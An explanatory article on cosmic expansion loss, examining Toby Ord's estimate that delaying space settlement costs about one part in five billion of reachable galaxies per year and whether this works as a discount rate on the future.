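# Cosmic expansion loss as a discount rate on the future

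## What is a discount rate, and what does delaying expansion into space cost?

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything leaving Earth, even light. A civilisation that hopes to spread through space therefore loses some of its possible territory by waiting. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the loss at about three galaxies for each year of delay. That is about one part in five billion of everything still within range, and the share will hardly change for many millions of years. When economists weigh future benefits against present ones, they shrink the future benefits by a fixed share for each year of delay, called the discount rate. Because the loss of galaxies follows a similar pattern, some suggest that cosmic expansion amounts to a discount rate on the future, one that comes from physics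 rather than impatience.

### Discount rates and discount factors

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than an earlier one. At a rate of 3%, a project that will yield 100 units of benefit in 50 years is worth 100/1.03⁵⁰, or about 22.8 units, today, because each year of waiting divides the benefit's present worth by 1.03. The discount factor for year 50, which is the weight given to a benefit that arrives then, is therefore about 0.228. For a rate r and a wait of t years, the factor is 1/(1 + r)ᵗ. When r is small, this is very close to exp(−rt), which theorists tend to prefer because it is easier to handle.

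The loss from delay has nearly the same form. If the reachable universe shrinks by a share D each year (the expansion loss rate), then leaving t years from now means being able to reach about (1 − D)ᵗ of today's total. At Ord's figure, 100 units shrink to 99.999999 over 50 years.

Even a modest discount rate makes the distant future count for almost nothing. In an essay on long-term comparisons, Ord points out that at 1% a year, a harm that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years is less bad than a single year of the same harm now. By year 500 the discount factor has fallen to about 0.007. At 1%, a constant harm that never ends counts about 100 times as much as its first year, so all the years from 500 onwards together count about 0.7 times as much as one year now.

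Discounting consumption is different from discounting well-being. *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economic literature by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, defines the social discount factor for a future date as the most units of consumption, meaning goods and services, worth giving up today to gain one unit at that date. The standard model in her survey also has a separate discount factor for well-being itself, and the two can differ a great deal. For example, someone can believe that an extra loaf of bread may do less good in a century, because people will be richer by then, and still hold that hunger in a century is exactly as bad as hunger now.

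### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build up a discount rate on consumption with the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the good that one more pound does them if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

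If consumption per person grows at rate g, it is exp(gt) times today's level after t years. An extra unit of consumption then does exp(−ηgt) times as much good as it would today. If welfare also counts for less merely because it comes later, it gets a further weight of exp(−δt). Multiplying the two weights gives exp(−(δ + ηg)t), so the discount rate is δ + ηg.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for appraising public projects, sets pure time preference at 0.5%, η (which the Treasury writes as µ) at 1 and growth at 2%, so the Ramsey rule gives 2.5%. The Treasury then adds 1% for "catastrophic risk", an allowance for natural disasters and other systemic shocks that ordinary appraisals leave out, for a total of 3.5%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report the Treasury commissioned, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) warn that the Ramsey rule is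 not an accounting identity. It comes from a very simple model of welfare, and its inputs are hard to estimate, so the resulting rates should not be read as very precise.

Very little of this carries over to the value of humanity's whole future, according to Ord in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter on how present actions could alter that future. The wealth term ηg justifies discounting money, because later recipients will probably be richer and benefit less from each pound. But Ord adds up value directly, so the term doesn't apply. He also sets pure time preference, δ, to zero. He cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations, and he thinks there are strong moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live. Many economists use a positive δ, so this step is open to dispute.

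Ord accepts that the risk of humanity not surviving to enjoy a later benefit could justify counting that benefit for less. But he prefers to include this risk in the probabilities of different futures, where it can vary over time and respond to what people do, rather than in a fixed discount rate. On this approach, a happy year a billion years from now counts as much as a happy year now, provided it happens. Catastrophe or the physical loss of resources can still reduce how much value the future holds.

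### The affectable universe

Distant galaxies recede from one another, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. The standard explanation is that the space between them is stretching, the way a rubber band stretches between marks drawn on it. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, dark energy makes the stretching accelerate, and in the long run all large distances will double about every 12 billion years.

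Cosmologists track positions in expanding space using comoving distance, which is ordinary distance divided by the factor by which space has stretched relative to today. Measuring it is like counting squares on a grid painted on a stretching rubber sheet. Galaxies that move only with the expansion stay on the same squares, so the comoving distance between them doesn't change.

Light always covers one light year of ordinary distance in a year, but once the squares of this grid have doubled in size, it crosses only half as many of them in that time, and after the next doubling a quarter as many. Its yearly progress across the grid shrinks so quickly that the total never passes a fixed limit. If distances already doubled exactly every 12 billion years, the limit for light leaving today would be 12 billion divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. Space is now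 stretching a little faster than that, and the true figure is about 16.5 billion.

Ord proposed calling the sphere with this radius the affectable universe. It contains everything that a signal or craft leaving here now could ever reach at up to the speed of light, including about 20 billion galaxies. Cosmologists already knew its boundary as the event horizon, but they usually defined it from an observer's point of view, as the distance from which an event happening now could eventually become visible here. Ord thinks this passive definition has hidden how much the boundary matters for what intelligent life could do. The affectable universe is far smaller than the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and contains fewer than 5% of its galaxies.

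It is also an upper limit, and real spacecraft might fall well short of it. A craft that sustained a tenth of light speed could get a tenth as far in every direction, so it could reach only about a thousandth of the volume.

A galaxy leaves the affectable universe without moving on the grid, because the distance a new signal can travel across the grid shrinks over time. A signal sent later misses the early years, when the squares are smallest and light crosses the most of them each year, so its limit is closer in. Galaxies just inside the old limit are now outside the new one. Nobody on Earth would notice the change, since old light from such a galaxy keeps arriving, ever dimmer and redder, though the galaxy's later history never comes into view.

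People often confuse the boundary of the affectable universe with the distance beyond which galaxies recede faster than light. Galaxies recede at light speed at about 14.4 billion light years, well inside the affectable universe. A signal sent towards a galaxy slightly beyond that distance can still arrive, because the expansion also carries the signal away from Earth, faster the further it gets.

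The expansion of space does not pull apart matter that is bound together strongly enough, which is why atoms, planets and galaxies keep their size. Gravity also holds together the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that include the Milky Way and Andromeda. Everything outside it is drifting away, and in about 150 billion years even the nearest neighbouring group will be out of reach. A civilisation that waited that long could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, out of the 20 billion it could reach by setting out today.

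All of this assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says that the model is not settled science, and that these limits might not hold if a model without accelerating expansion replaced it.

### From lives per second to a yearly share

*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, began the argument about delay by estimating how many lives go unlived while the resources of nearby space are unused. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that an advanced civilisation could use the output of each star to run about 10⁴² computations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ a second. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. A hundred-year life lasts about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about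 3 × 10²⁸ whole lives, for which Bostrom gives the round figure of 10²⁹.

According to the entry on the subject at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the estimate of 10²⁹ depends not only on astronomy but also on the assumption that whatever makes a brain matter morally comes from how it functions, not what it is made of. Someone who doubts that a computation can be conscious will reject that number, but not the idea that starlight is being wasted.

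Bostrom's loss also differs from the loss of galaxies over the horizon. The Virgo Supercluster is close enough that a year's delay does not put it out of range, but its stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. The burn-out rate is the share of usable stellar energy that radiates away unused each year. A full account of the losses from delay would include both this rate and the expansion loss rate.

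Although 10²⁹ lives are at stake every second, Bostrom held that even a small gain in the chance of ever expanding into space would be worth millions of years of delay. His reason was existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future, far more than would be lost through delay.

Comparing a certain small loss with an uncertain huge one requires expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 0.1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 0.1% of everything.

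The AI researcher Paul Christiano then expressed the loss from delay as a share too. In *Astronomical waste* (2013), a blog post that borrowed Bostrom's title, he argued from the age of the universe that its accessible value is unlikely to be falling by more than about one part in ten billion a year. Most of Bostrom's inputs don't affect this share. If a brain needs a thousand times fewer computations than he assumed, a thousand times more lives are lost per second, but the remaining starlight could also support a thousand times more lives, so the share lost stays the same. In the EA Forum entry's comparison, a decade of delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% existential risk over the same decade reduces it by a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

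Ord (2020) brought the relative figure to a wider readership in *The precipice*, his book on existential risk. He writes that the yearly loss is only "about one part in five billion", though galaxies that recede for ever might seem to call for a desperate rush. He holds that this relative loss is the one that matters. His 2021 paper set out the cosmology behind the number. Ord's figure is about twice Christiano's bound, a small gap given that Christiano aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

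Ord's claim that only the relative loss matters holds when delay is weighed against something that also grows with the size of the future. Existential risk does, since a catastrophe destroys a share of whatever there was to lose. Doubling the number of reachable galaxies would therefore double the loss from both delay and extinction. But if avoiding delay imposes a fixed cost on people now, such as a few years of higher taxes to pay for an earlier launch, the size of the future does not cancel out. For anyone who simply adds up lives, three galaxies a year is then an enormous loss compared with the taxes.

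## How large is the yearly loss, and how is it calculated?

Ord's figure of one part in five billion can be calculated with little more than school geometry. The affectable universe is a sphere whose radius, measured on the comoving grid, shrinks by about one light year every year. The galaxies in the thin outer shell are lost, so the share lost each year is the volume of that shell divided by the volume of the whole sphere.

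### The shrinking sphere

Write a for the scale factor, the size of space relative to today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 once all large distances have doubled. In a short time dt, light covers a distance c dt, where c is the speed of light. But the squares of the grid have grown by the factor a, so on the grid the light advances only c dt/a. Adding up these steps from a departure at time t into the endless future gives the comoving radius of the affectable universe, L:

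L(t) = ∫ c dt′/a(t′), from t′ = t to infinity

Ord gets the same radius by subtraction. Light that left at the Big Bang will eventually cross 62.9 billion light years of the grid, and it has crossed 46.4 billion so far. Light that leaves today will cover the same grid distance from now on as that older light, so it can cross only the remaining 16.5 billion.

A signal that leaves a year late misses the first year of this sum and nothing else. The first year's progress is 1/a light years, which today is exactly one light year. Trimming a thin layer of thickness ΔL from a sphere of radius L removes 4πL²ΔL of its volume of 4πL³/3, which is a share of 3ΔL/L. (The 3 comes from the three dimensions of space. Shortening every side of a cube by 1% likewise removes about 3% of it.) The expansion loss rate is therefore

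D = 3 × (1/a)/L = 3/16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to five.

Counting galaxies gives the same answer. A shell one light year thick and 16.5 billion light years in radius has the same volume as about 3,400 cubes, each a million light years on a side. Ord takes a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube from a recent survey estimate, which puts about three galaxies in the shell. This is an average, since galaxies in the same group or cluster cross the boundary together.

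At the same density, the affectable universe would contain 17.5 billion galaxies, which Ord rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. The true number could be much higher if astronomers have missed many small, faint galaxies. That would raise the number lost each year and the number still within reach by the same factor, so D would not change.

### Why top speed cancels out

Spacecraft will travel slower than light, possibly far slower. A craft that maintains a constant fraction f of light speed can reach a comoving distance of fL, and a year's delay reduces its range by f light years. The share of volume lost is therefore 3f/(fL), and f cancels, leaving 3/L as before. At a tenth of light speed, both the number of galaxies a civilisation can reach and the number it loses each year are a thousandth of what they would be at light speed.

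Ord finds that the results hold for speeds between 2% and 100% of light speed. The lower limit exists because cosmologists treat matter as roughly uniform only over distances above about 300 million light years, and a craft needs about 2% of light speed to get that far. Slower craft would stay within a region where one rich galaxy cluster or one large void could change the result. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a craft launched from Earth might not escape the Milky Way.

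A coasting craft gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes, because expansion reduces its momentum. Ord says this can cut its range by as much as half. The craft can avoid this by continuing to thrust, or by stopping at galaxies along the way and accelerating again. Coasting hardly affects the proportional loss, though, because it roughly halves the range whether the craft leaves now or in a billion years.

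Speed does matter if it improves during the wait. Ord notes that a year's delay would make up for the loss it causes if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. A third of that increase would actually be enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. Going from 50% to 51% of light speed adds about 6% to the volume, which makes up for more than 300 million years of delay.

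### An almost exponential decline

If D were constant, the reachable universe would shrink along an exact exponential curve, as the value of a benefit does under a constant discount rate. D does change, but very little. Ord does not work this out in his paper, but his figures are enough to do so.

It helps to go back to ordinary distance, which cosmologists call proper distance. Let P be the proper radius of the affectable universe, so that P = aL. The formula for D then becomes

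D = 3c/P

Since a = 1 today, P is also 16.5 billion light years now. Two effects pull on it from here. The expansion of space carries the boundary outwards at a speed HP, where H is the expansion rate, and meanwhile the boundary slips inwards past the galaxies at the speed of light. The net change is

dP/dt = HP − c

Ord uses a present expansion rate of 1/(14.4 billion years), so HP is now about 1.15 times the speed of light. P is therefore growing by only about 0.15 light years a year.

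The growth will also peter out, because H is falling. Its value depends on what space contains:

H = H₀ × √(0.308/a³ + 0.692)

Here H₀ is the present expansion rate, 0.308 is the share of matter in today's energy density and 0.692 is the share of dark energy. Radiation adds a very small further term. Matter thins out as space grows, so its term shrinks towards zero, while dark energy in the standard model keeps a constant density. In the long run H settles at √0.692/(14.4 billion years), or 1/(17.3 billion years). The outward and inward motions then balance at P = 17.3 billion light years, the final radius that Ord gives. By then D will have fallen by less than 5%, from 1.82 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.73 × 10⁻¹⁰, over tens of billions of years.

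The affectable universe eventually becomes a sphere of fixed size, and the galaxies inside it spread apart and drift out. Distances then double every 12 billion years, so volumes double and the number of galaxies in the sphere halves every 4 billion years. D is slightly higher today, which makes the first halving a little quicker. Adding up the loss year by year with Ord's parameters gives a half-life of about 3.9 billion years.

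Ord lists the losses for a range of delays, which we can check against. The middle column below assumes D stays at today's value.

| Delay | Loss at a constant D | Ord's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.018% | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 0.18% | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | 17% | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | 84% | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | over 99.99999999% | about 99.9999997% |

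Down to the 10-billion-year row, the columns differ only by rounding. D should fall gradually, and allowing for this lowers the 10-billion-year loss from 84% to 83%.

The last row differs for another reason. The exponential curve approaches zero, but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group never leave, so the fraction remaining can't fall below 55 in 20 billion, or about three billionths. The curve would fall below this minimum about 113 billion years from now, but it becomes unreliable well before that. In about 70 billion years the comoving radius will have shrunk to 300 million light years, and below that size the count depends on where the nearest clusters lie. Slower craft reach the minimum sooner. Ord estimates that the Local Group becomes isolated about 80 billion years from now for craft travelling at 2% of light speed, compared with 150 billion for light.

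Once the Local Group is isolated, D is zero and waiting costs no more galaxies.

### Starlight that nobody collects

Stellar burn-out adds to the loss of galaxies, by an amount that depends on what a civilisation could get out of a star.

The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or 1.3 × 10³⁴ joules a year. A star of its kind shines for about ten billion years, so a year of sunlight is about 10⁻¹⁰ of its lifetime output from nuclear fusion. The Sun is around halfway through its life, so a year of sunlight is nearer 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its remaining output. For a civilisation that could only collect sunlight, the fraction lost each year as the Sun burns out would be about as large as D.

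But fusion releases very little of the energy in matter. By E = mc², the Sun's whole mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, and a year of sunlight is only 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of that. Nobody knows how to convert all of a star into usable energy, but there may be ways to do much better than fusion. Ord notes that matter spiralling into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light. A civilisation able to feed stars to black holes would lose about 1.2 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's usable energy for each year it waited, less than a hundredth of D. Ord concludes that if anything like this is possible, the starlight lost before a civilisation arrives is insignificant.

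The Sun is brighter than most stars and will die sooner, so its rate is a poor guide to stars in general. Ord gives no overall burn-out rate, but his totals allow a rough estimate. He estimates that all the starlight in the affectable universe has a power of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules a year. He also counts between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average of half the Sun's mass. The upper count conflicts with his other figures, because that many stars would have as much mass-energy as everything in the affectable universe, dark energy included. At the lower count, the stars' mass-energy is about 9 × 10⁶⁷ joules, and less than 0.1% of it will ever emerge as starlight. The stars therefore emit at least 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ of their total starlight each year.

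This burn-out rate is well below the Sun's, presumably because much of the fuel is in red dwarfs, small dim stars that can burn for trillions of years. Both losses are small enough to add together, so for a civilisation that lives on starlight alone, D plus the burn-out rate is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

The estimate is based on today's stars, but the travellers would arrive much later. Ord calculates that, even at light speed, they would need 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and about 100 billion to reach 99% of them. Delaying departure by a year delays every arrival by at least a year, so the starlight lost is mostly light from the far future. By then many of today's stars will have burnt out, and red dwarfs may make up a much higher proportion of the rest.

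### When arriving early matters

A civilisation that lives on starlight gains more by reaching a star early, because it can collect the star's light for longer. To see how this changes the loss, consider a simple model in which space is not expanding, settlers spread outwards at light speed, and all the stars go out together when the settlers are R light years from home. The civilisation's gain is measured in star-years, which are the years of light collected from each star, added up over all the stars reached.

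Doubling R lets the settlers reach eight times as many stars. The time left also doubles, so on average they collect light from each star for twice as long. The number of star-years therefore grows by a factor of 2³ × 2 = 2⁴, or sixteen.

A star at distance x gives R − x years of light, and the number of stars at that distance is proportional to 4πx². Adding up 4πx²(R − x) from x = 0 to x = R gives πR⁴/3. A year's delay shortens R by one light year, which removes 4/R of the total. If R were 16.5 billion light years, the loss would be 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or one part in about four billion.

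Real space expands, and the stars will not all go out together. With expansion included and Ord's parameters, the loss from a year's delay depends on how long the stars shine. If every star went out 10 billion years from now, a year's delay would lose about 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the star-years. The loss falls to about 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the stars last 100 billion years, and to about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost exactly D, if they last a trillion years.

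The effect of the fourth power becomes negligible because losing a year of light hardly matters at a star that shines for a trillion years, though the number of galaxies reached is still just as important. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and new ones will keep forming for at least a trillion, so D is a fair approximation even for a civilisation that runs on starlight. A civilisation that cared mostly about bright, short-lived stars would face a higher rate.

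### An estimate from the age of the universe

Christiano arrived at a similar figure using almost no cosmology. The universe has existed for more than ten billion years. If a cosmic process destroyed much more than one part in ten billion of the accessible value each year, nearly everything would be gone already, and it would be a strange coincidence to be alive just as the last of it disappeared. So even before looking at any evidence, we shouldn't expect a much faster loss. He then checked the known processes, including expansion and stars burning out, and found them slow enough to be consistent with this limit.

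If the loss had been one part in a billion a year since the Big Bang, about a millionth of the original value would be left after 13.8 billion years. At one part in ten billion a year, about a quarter would be left.

The premise of this argument, that most of the value cannot have gone already, is false for expansion. The greatest comoving radius anything could have reached from here has shrunk from 62.9 billion light years at the Big Bang to 16.5 billion now, so about 98% of the volume once within reach can no longer be reached. The average loss over that time is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. D is still close enough to Christiano's round number for an argument about orders of magnitude. It is 1.8 times that number, and 2.5 times the 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ that comes from using the universe's actual age of 13.8 billion years.

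In the argument's defence, Ord's figures imply that two thirds of the original reachable volume was lost in the first billion years, when civilisations could hardly have existed. But the premise still fails if the loss is measured from a later date. When the universe was 4.1 billion years old, the reachable region had half its original radius, and about 86% of the volume reachable then has since been lost.

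The argument also weakens as the universe ages. The limit it sets, one divided by the age of the universe, keeps falling, while D levels off at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With Ord's parameters, D was below this limit until the universe was about four billion years old and has been above it since. When the universe is 100 billion years old, D will be 17 times the limit. The two are close today only because the universe's present age, 13.8 billion years, happens to be close to the timescale dark energy sets for expansion, 17.3 billion years.

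The age argument therefore adds little to the direct calculation of D. It is more useful as evidence against processes that nobody has thought of. If an unknown process had removed one part in a million each year since the Big Bang, essentially nothing would be left, so the existence of billions of galaxies is good evidence against it. Our survival so far is weaker evidence against a process that would also wipe out any observers, because nobody would be left to notice it.

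### If dark energy is not constant

Even today's value of D depends partly on a forecast, since L adds up light's progress over the whole future. Ord classifies the alternatives to the standard model by w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. With a fixed w between −1 and −1/3, expansion would still accelerate and galaxies would still pass out of reach, but D would keep falling instead of levelling off. Above −1/3, there would be no limit to how far light could travel, so D would be zero. Below −1, expansion would tear everything apart, even atoms, within a finite time, and D would rise steeply as that time approached.

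Recent surveys provide some evidence that dark energy changes over time. *Constraining Dynamical Dark Energy with Tomographic Galaxy and CMB Weak Lensing* (2026) reports a 3.0σ deviation from constant dark energy in combined data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) and the Dark Energy Survey. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually require 5σ before claiming a discovery. DESI's second data release draws on over 14 million galaxies and quasars, and according to *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026), it traces the expansion far enough back in time to be a sensitive test of whether dark energy has changed.

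If dark energy kept fading until expansion stopped accelerating for good, D would be zero, and the only physical disadvantage of waiting would be arriving later, at older stars. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) also describes a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse. Distant galaxies would then move back towards us, but every journey would have to end before the collapse, so delay would again put some galaxies out of reach.

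## Is the loss a discount rate, and is it objective?

The expansion loss rate D depends on the date when a civilisation sets out. A discount rate normally applies to the date when somebody enjoys a benefit. On Earth the two dates tend to move together. For example, a railway that opens a year late carries all its passengers a year late. In space the dates can be billions of years apart, so whether D works as a discount rate depends on which date a decision changes.

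### Starting late and enjoying late

Let V(s) be the total value of the future if expansion starts s years from now, and suppose for the moment that value is proportional to the number of galaxies reached. Then

V(s) = V(0) × exp(−Ds)

A one-year delay multiplies the total by exp(−D), or about 0.99999999982. Pure time preference works the same way. If every future event happens a year later, someone who discounts welfare at rate δ multiplies the total by exp(−δ).

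The two can also operate together. Let u(t) be the welfare that people would enjoy t years after a departure today. If departure slips to year s, the loss of galaxies shrinks each u(t) to exp(−Ds)u(t), and time preference gives it the weight exp(−δ(s + t)). The factor exp(−(D + δ)s) is common to every term, so

V(s) = V(0) × exp(−(D + δ)s)

We can work out the sum D + δ from how V falls as s grows, but not how much of it comes from physics and how much from impatience. To separate them, we have to keep the start date fixed and change the date of a single benefit.

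A civilisation that is ready to leave today but waits a million years loses 0.018% of the galaxies it could have reached, about three million of them, and 0.018% of the value. A pure time preference equal to D would give the same loss of value.

Now suppose it left on time, settled a distant galaxy and stored enough energy there for a trillion happy lives. The settlers can use the energy at once or a billion years later. If the store doesn't leak, cosmic expansion doesn't reduce it, and there will be a trillion happy lives either way. But someone who discounted welfare at 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year would count the later trillion lives as only about 830 billion.

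Using D as a weight on welfare would also defeat the purpose of measuring it. Half of the reachable galaxies would take more than 30 billion years to reach, even at light speed. A life in year 30 billion would get a weight of about 0.4%, so the weighting would remove most of the value of the galaxies whose loss D is supposed to measure. Ord expects that most lives could be lived even later, after the galaxy groups have lost contact with one another. A life a trillion years from now would get a weight below 10⁻⁷⁰.

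D is better described as a depreciation rate, which is the share of a stock that wears away each year. The stock here is the set of galaxies that a civilisation could still claim, and it shrinks only until the civilisation sets out. Because leaving stops the loss, D is also an opportunity cost of waiting. The loss is a reason to leave soon, but it doesn't make a benefit worth less because it comes later. Bostrom used the term "opportunity cost" in the subtitle of his 2003 paper, and he assumed no time discounting in his main argument.

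D can still reasonably be called a discount rate. Nobody alive today can choose when consumption happens in another galaxy, but a war or a change in research policy might shift the whole of later history by a few years. For choices like these, D enters the calculation where a discount rate would. Discount rates don't always express impatience either, since the Treasury's rate includes allowances for growing wealth and for catastrophe.

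*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper on how very old civilisations might use their resources, cites the philosopher John Broome for the view that it makes economic sense to discount the prices of commodities, but perhaps not value itself. A start date is like a commodity, because starting next year is worth slightly less than starting today, when more galaxies are within reach.

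So D can serve as a discount rate on start dates, but not on delays that leave the start date unchanged. If a hospital opens a year late, its patients lose a year of treatment, but the delay probably doesn't put any galaxies out of reach. Even a delay in space research may not put any out of reach. If engines will take 300 years to develop and life support 200, losing a year on life support doesn't postpone the launch.

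### From a share of galaxies to a share of value

As a share of galaxies, D is about as objective as anything in cosmology. Two civilisations with completely different values would calculate the same figure if they lived at the same cosmic date. But a rate at which *value* decays also depends on how much value each additional galaxy adds, which is an ethical question.

Suppose N reachable galaxies would produce a total value of f(N). A year's delay removes DN galaxies, and each of the last few galaxies adds about f′(N), the slope of the value curve. The share of value lost each year is therefore

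D × N f′(N)/f(N)

The factor after D is the elasticity of value, the percentage by which value rises when the number of galaxies rises by 1%. It equals 1 if value is proportional to N. The table gives results for this and some other assumptions, using 20 billion galaxies now and the Local Group's 55 after 150 billion years.

| Value of N galaxies | Share lost in the first year of delay | Value left after a delay of 150 billion years |
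|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000003% |
| Proportional to √N | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.005% |
| Proportional to ln N | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 17% |
| Proportional to N/(N + 1,000) | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5% |
| Only the Local Group matters | burn-out only | all except what burns out |

The first row suits someone who adds up happy lives and expects each galaxy to support about the same number. The second row is an example of a power law. If value is proportional to N^α, the yearly loss is αD. With α = 1/2, four times as many galaxies are worth only twice as much. Sandberg and colleagues allow that value might instead grow faster than resources. With α = 2, a year's delay would lose 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the value, or twice D.

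If value is proportional to the logarithm of N, every doubling of N adds the same amount of value, and the loss is D/ln N. This figure depends on the unit used to count N. Since ln 1 = 0, counting in galaxies means that a civilisation with a single galaxy has no value. Counting in stars moves the zero point down to a single star. With Ord's lower figure of 10²¹ stars, the yearly loss is then about 4 × 10⁻¹², half the figure in the table, though the same physical resources are disappearing. Under a power law, the choice of unit doesn't affect the loss, because changing the unit multiplies all the values by the same number.

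The fourth row describes value with an upper limit. With 1,000 galaxies a civilisation is halfway to the maximum, and with 20 billion it is so close that losing a few makes almost no difference. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations with bounded goals might stay at home. But the yearly loss eventually grows, and a civilisation that waits until only the Local Group is left ends up with 5% of the maximum.

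Bostrom considered that part of the good might be diversity, which could become harder to increase as the population grows. His argument about waste still holds if a significant part of the good adds up across people. Suppose that 1% of the value of a 20-billion-galaxy future is proportional to N and the rest has already reached its limit. The yearly loss is then 1% of D, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹².

On a wide class of views, the loss from expansion is at most D, or one part in 5.5 billion a year. If each additional galaxy adds no more value than the one before it, and a future with no galaxies is worth at least zero, the elasticity can't exceed 1. People who accept these two assumptions can agree on this limit even if they disagree about almost everything else.

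Contact between settlements can matter as well as their number. According to Ord, the region from which explorers could still send reports home has half the radius of the affectable universe and contains about 2 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by half a light year a year, so the share lost is still D. But Sandberg and colleagues conclude that if value requires permanent contact, expanding far beyond a supercluster would add little, because the galaxies would eventually drift apart. A civilisation that wanted only to settle the Virgo cluster, with its thousand or so galaxies, would lose nothing to cosmic expansion until the cluster was about to pass out of reach, around 100 billion years from now.

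A civilisation that never leaves the Local Group faces only the burn-out rate. If the Local Group's stars are typical, that rate is at least 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ a year for a civilisation living on starlight, and far less for one that can feed stars to black holes.

All these cases assume that settled galaxies would be good. Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that the lives in them would be worth living, since any civilisation capable of settling a supercluster could probably provide decent conditions. If the lives would instead be miserable, D is the share of a future harm that each year of delay prevents.

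### Saving energy for a colder universe

Galaxies and starlight may be the wrong resources to count. If computation is what matters, perhaps because future minds will run on computers, the same energy might support far more of it later.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The coldest place to put the heat is usually the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. Its temperature is now about 2.7 K and halves each time distances in the universe double. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will reach a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

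They propose that advanced civilisations might therefore gather resources early and then "aestivate", which means sleeping through a hot summer. At the floor temperature, the Earth's mass-energy could power more computation than the observable universe could today. Waiting need not feel long to a civilisation that can pause its minds, so even one with some time preference might accept the delay.

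The full factor of 10³⁰ is probably unachievable. Sandberg and colleagues expect quantum effects to become the main source of errors below about 10⁻⁸ K, a temperature they expect in around 270 billion years. Waiting only until then would still multiply the computation from each joule by almost 300 million.

Stored energy would thus gain computing power at a long-run rate of 1 part in 17.3 billion a year, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹. In the long run D is exactly three times this rate, because when space stretches by some factor, the temperature falls by that factor and the number of reachable galaxies falls by its cube. So a civilisation that delays both gathering and using its resources by 12 billion years reaches about an eighth as many galaxies and gets about twice as much computation from each joule, which leaves it with about a quarter as much computation overall. If it gathers the resources now and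 delays only their use, it keeps all the galaxies and still gets about twice as much computation from each joule.

A civilisation that plans to wait for the floor temperature will use everything it gathers at that temperature, no matter when it sets out. It therefore gains nothing by setting out late, and its loss from the delay is D.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute the physics of aestivation in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They argue that computation uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's present disorder and the most disorder it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, however warm the sky is.

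Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the waste heat into the cold rock, until both are at the same temperature. The number of erasures depends on how much more entropy the rocks can hold than they had at the start, not on the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues think the original argument wrongly assumed that the waste had to go into the sky, when the universe today has many other places to put it.

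Waiting does help once all the civilisation's matter has reached a single temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then between that matter and the sky, and the number of possible erasures is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x

where x is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the sky. This is about 94 when x is 100, and about 992 when x is 1,000, so a sky ten times colder allows roughly ten times as many erasures. Exploiting every small drop in temperature as it comes would waste nearly all of this. The erasures from each drop are proportional to its square, so if the drops are half as large, there are twice as many of them but the total is halved.

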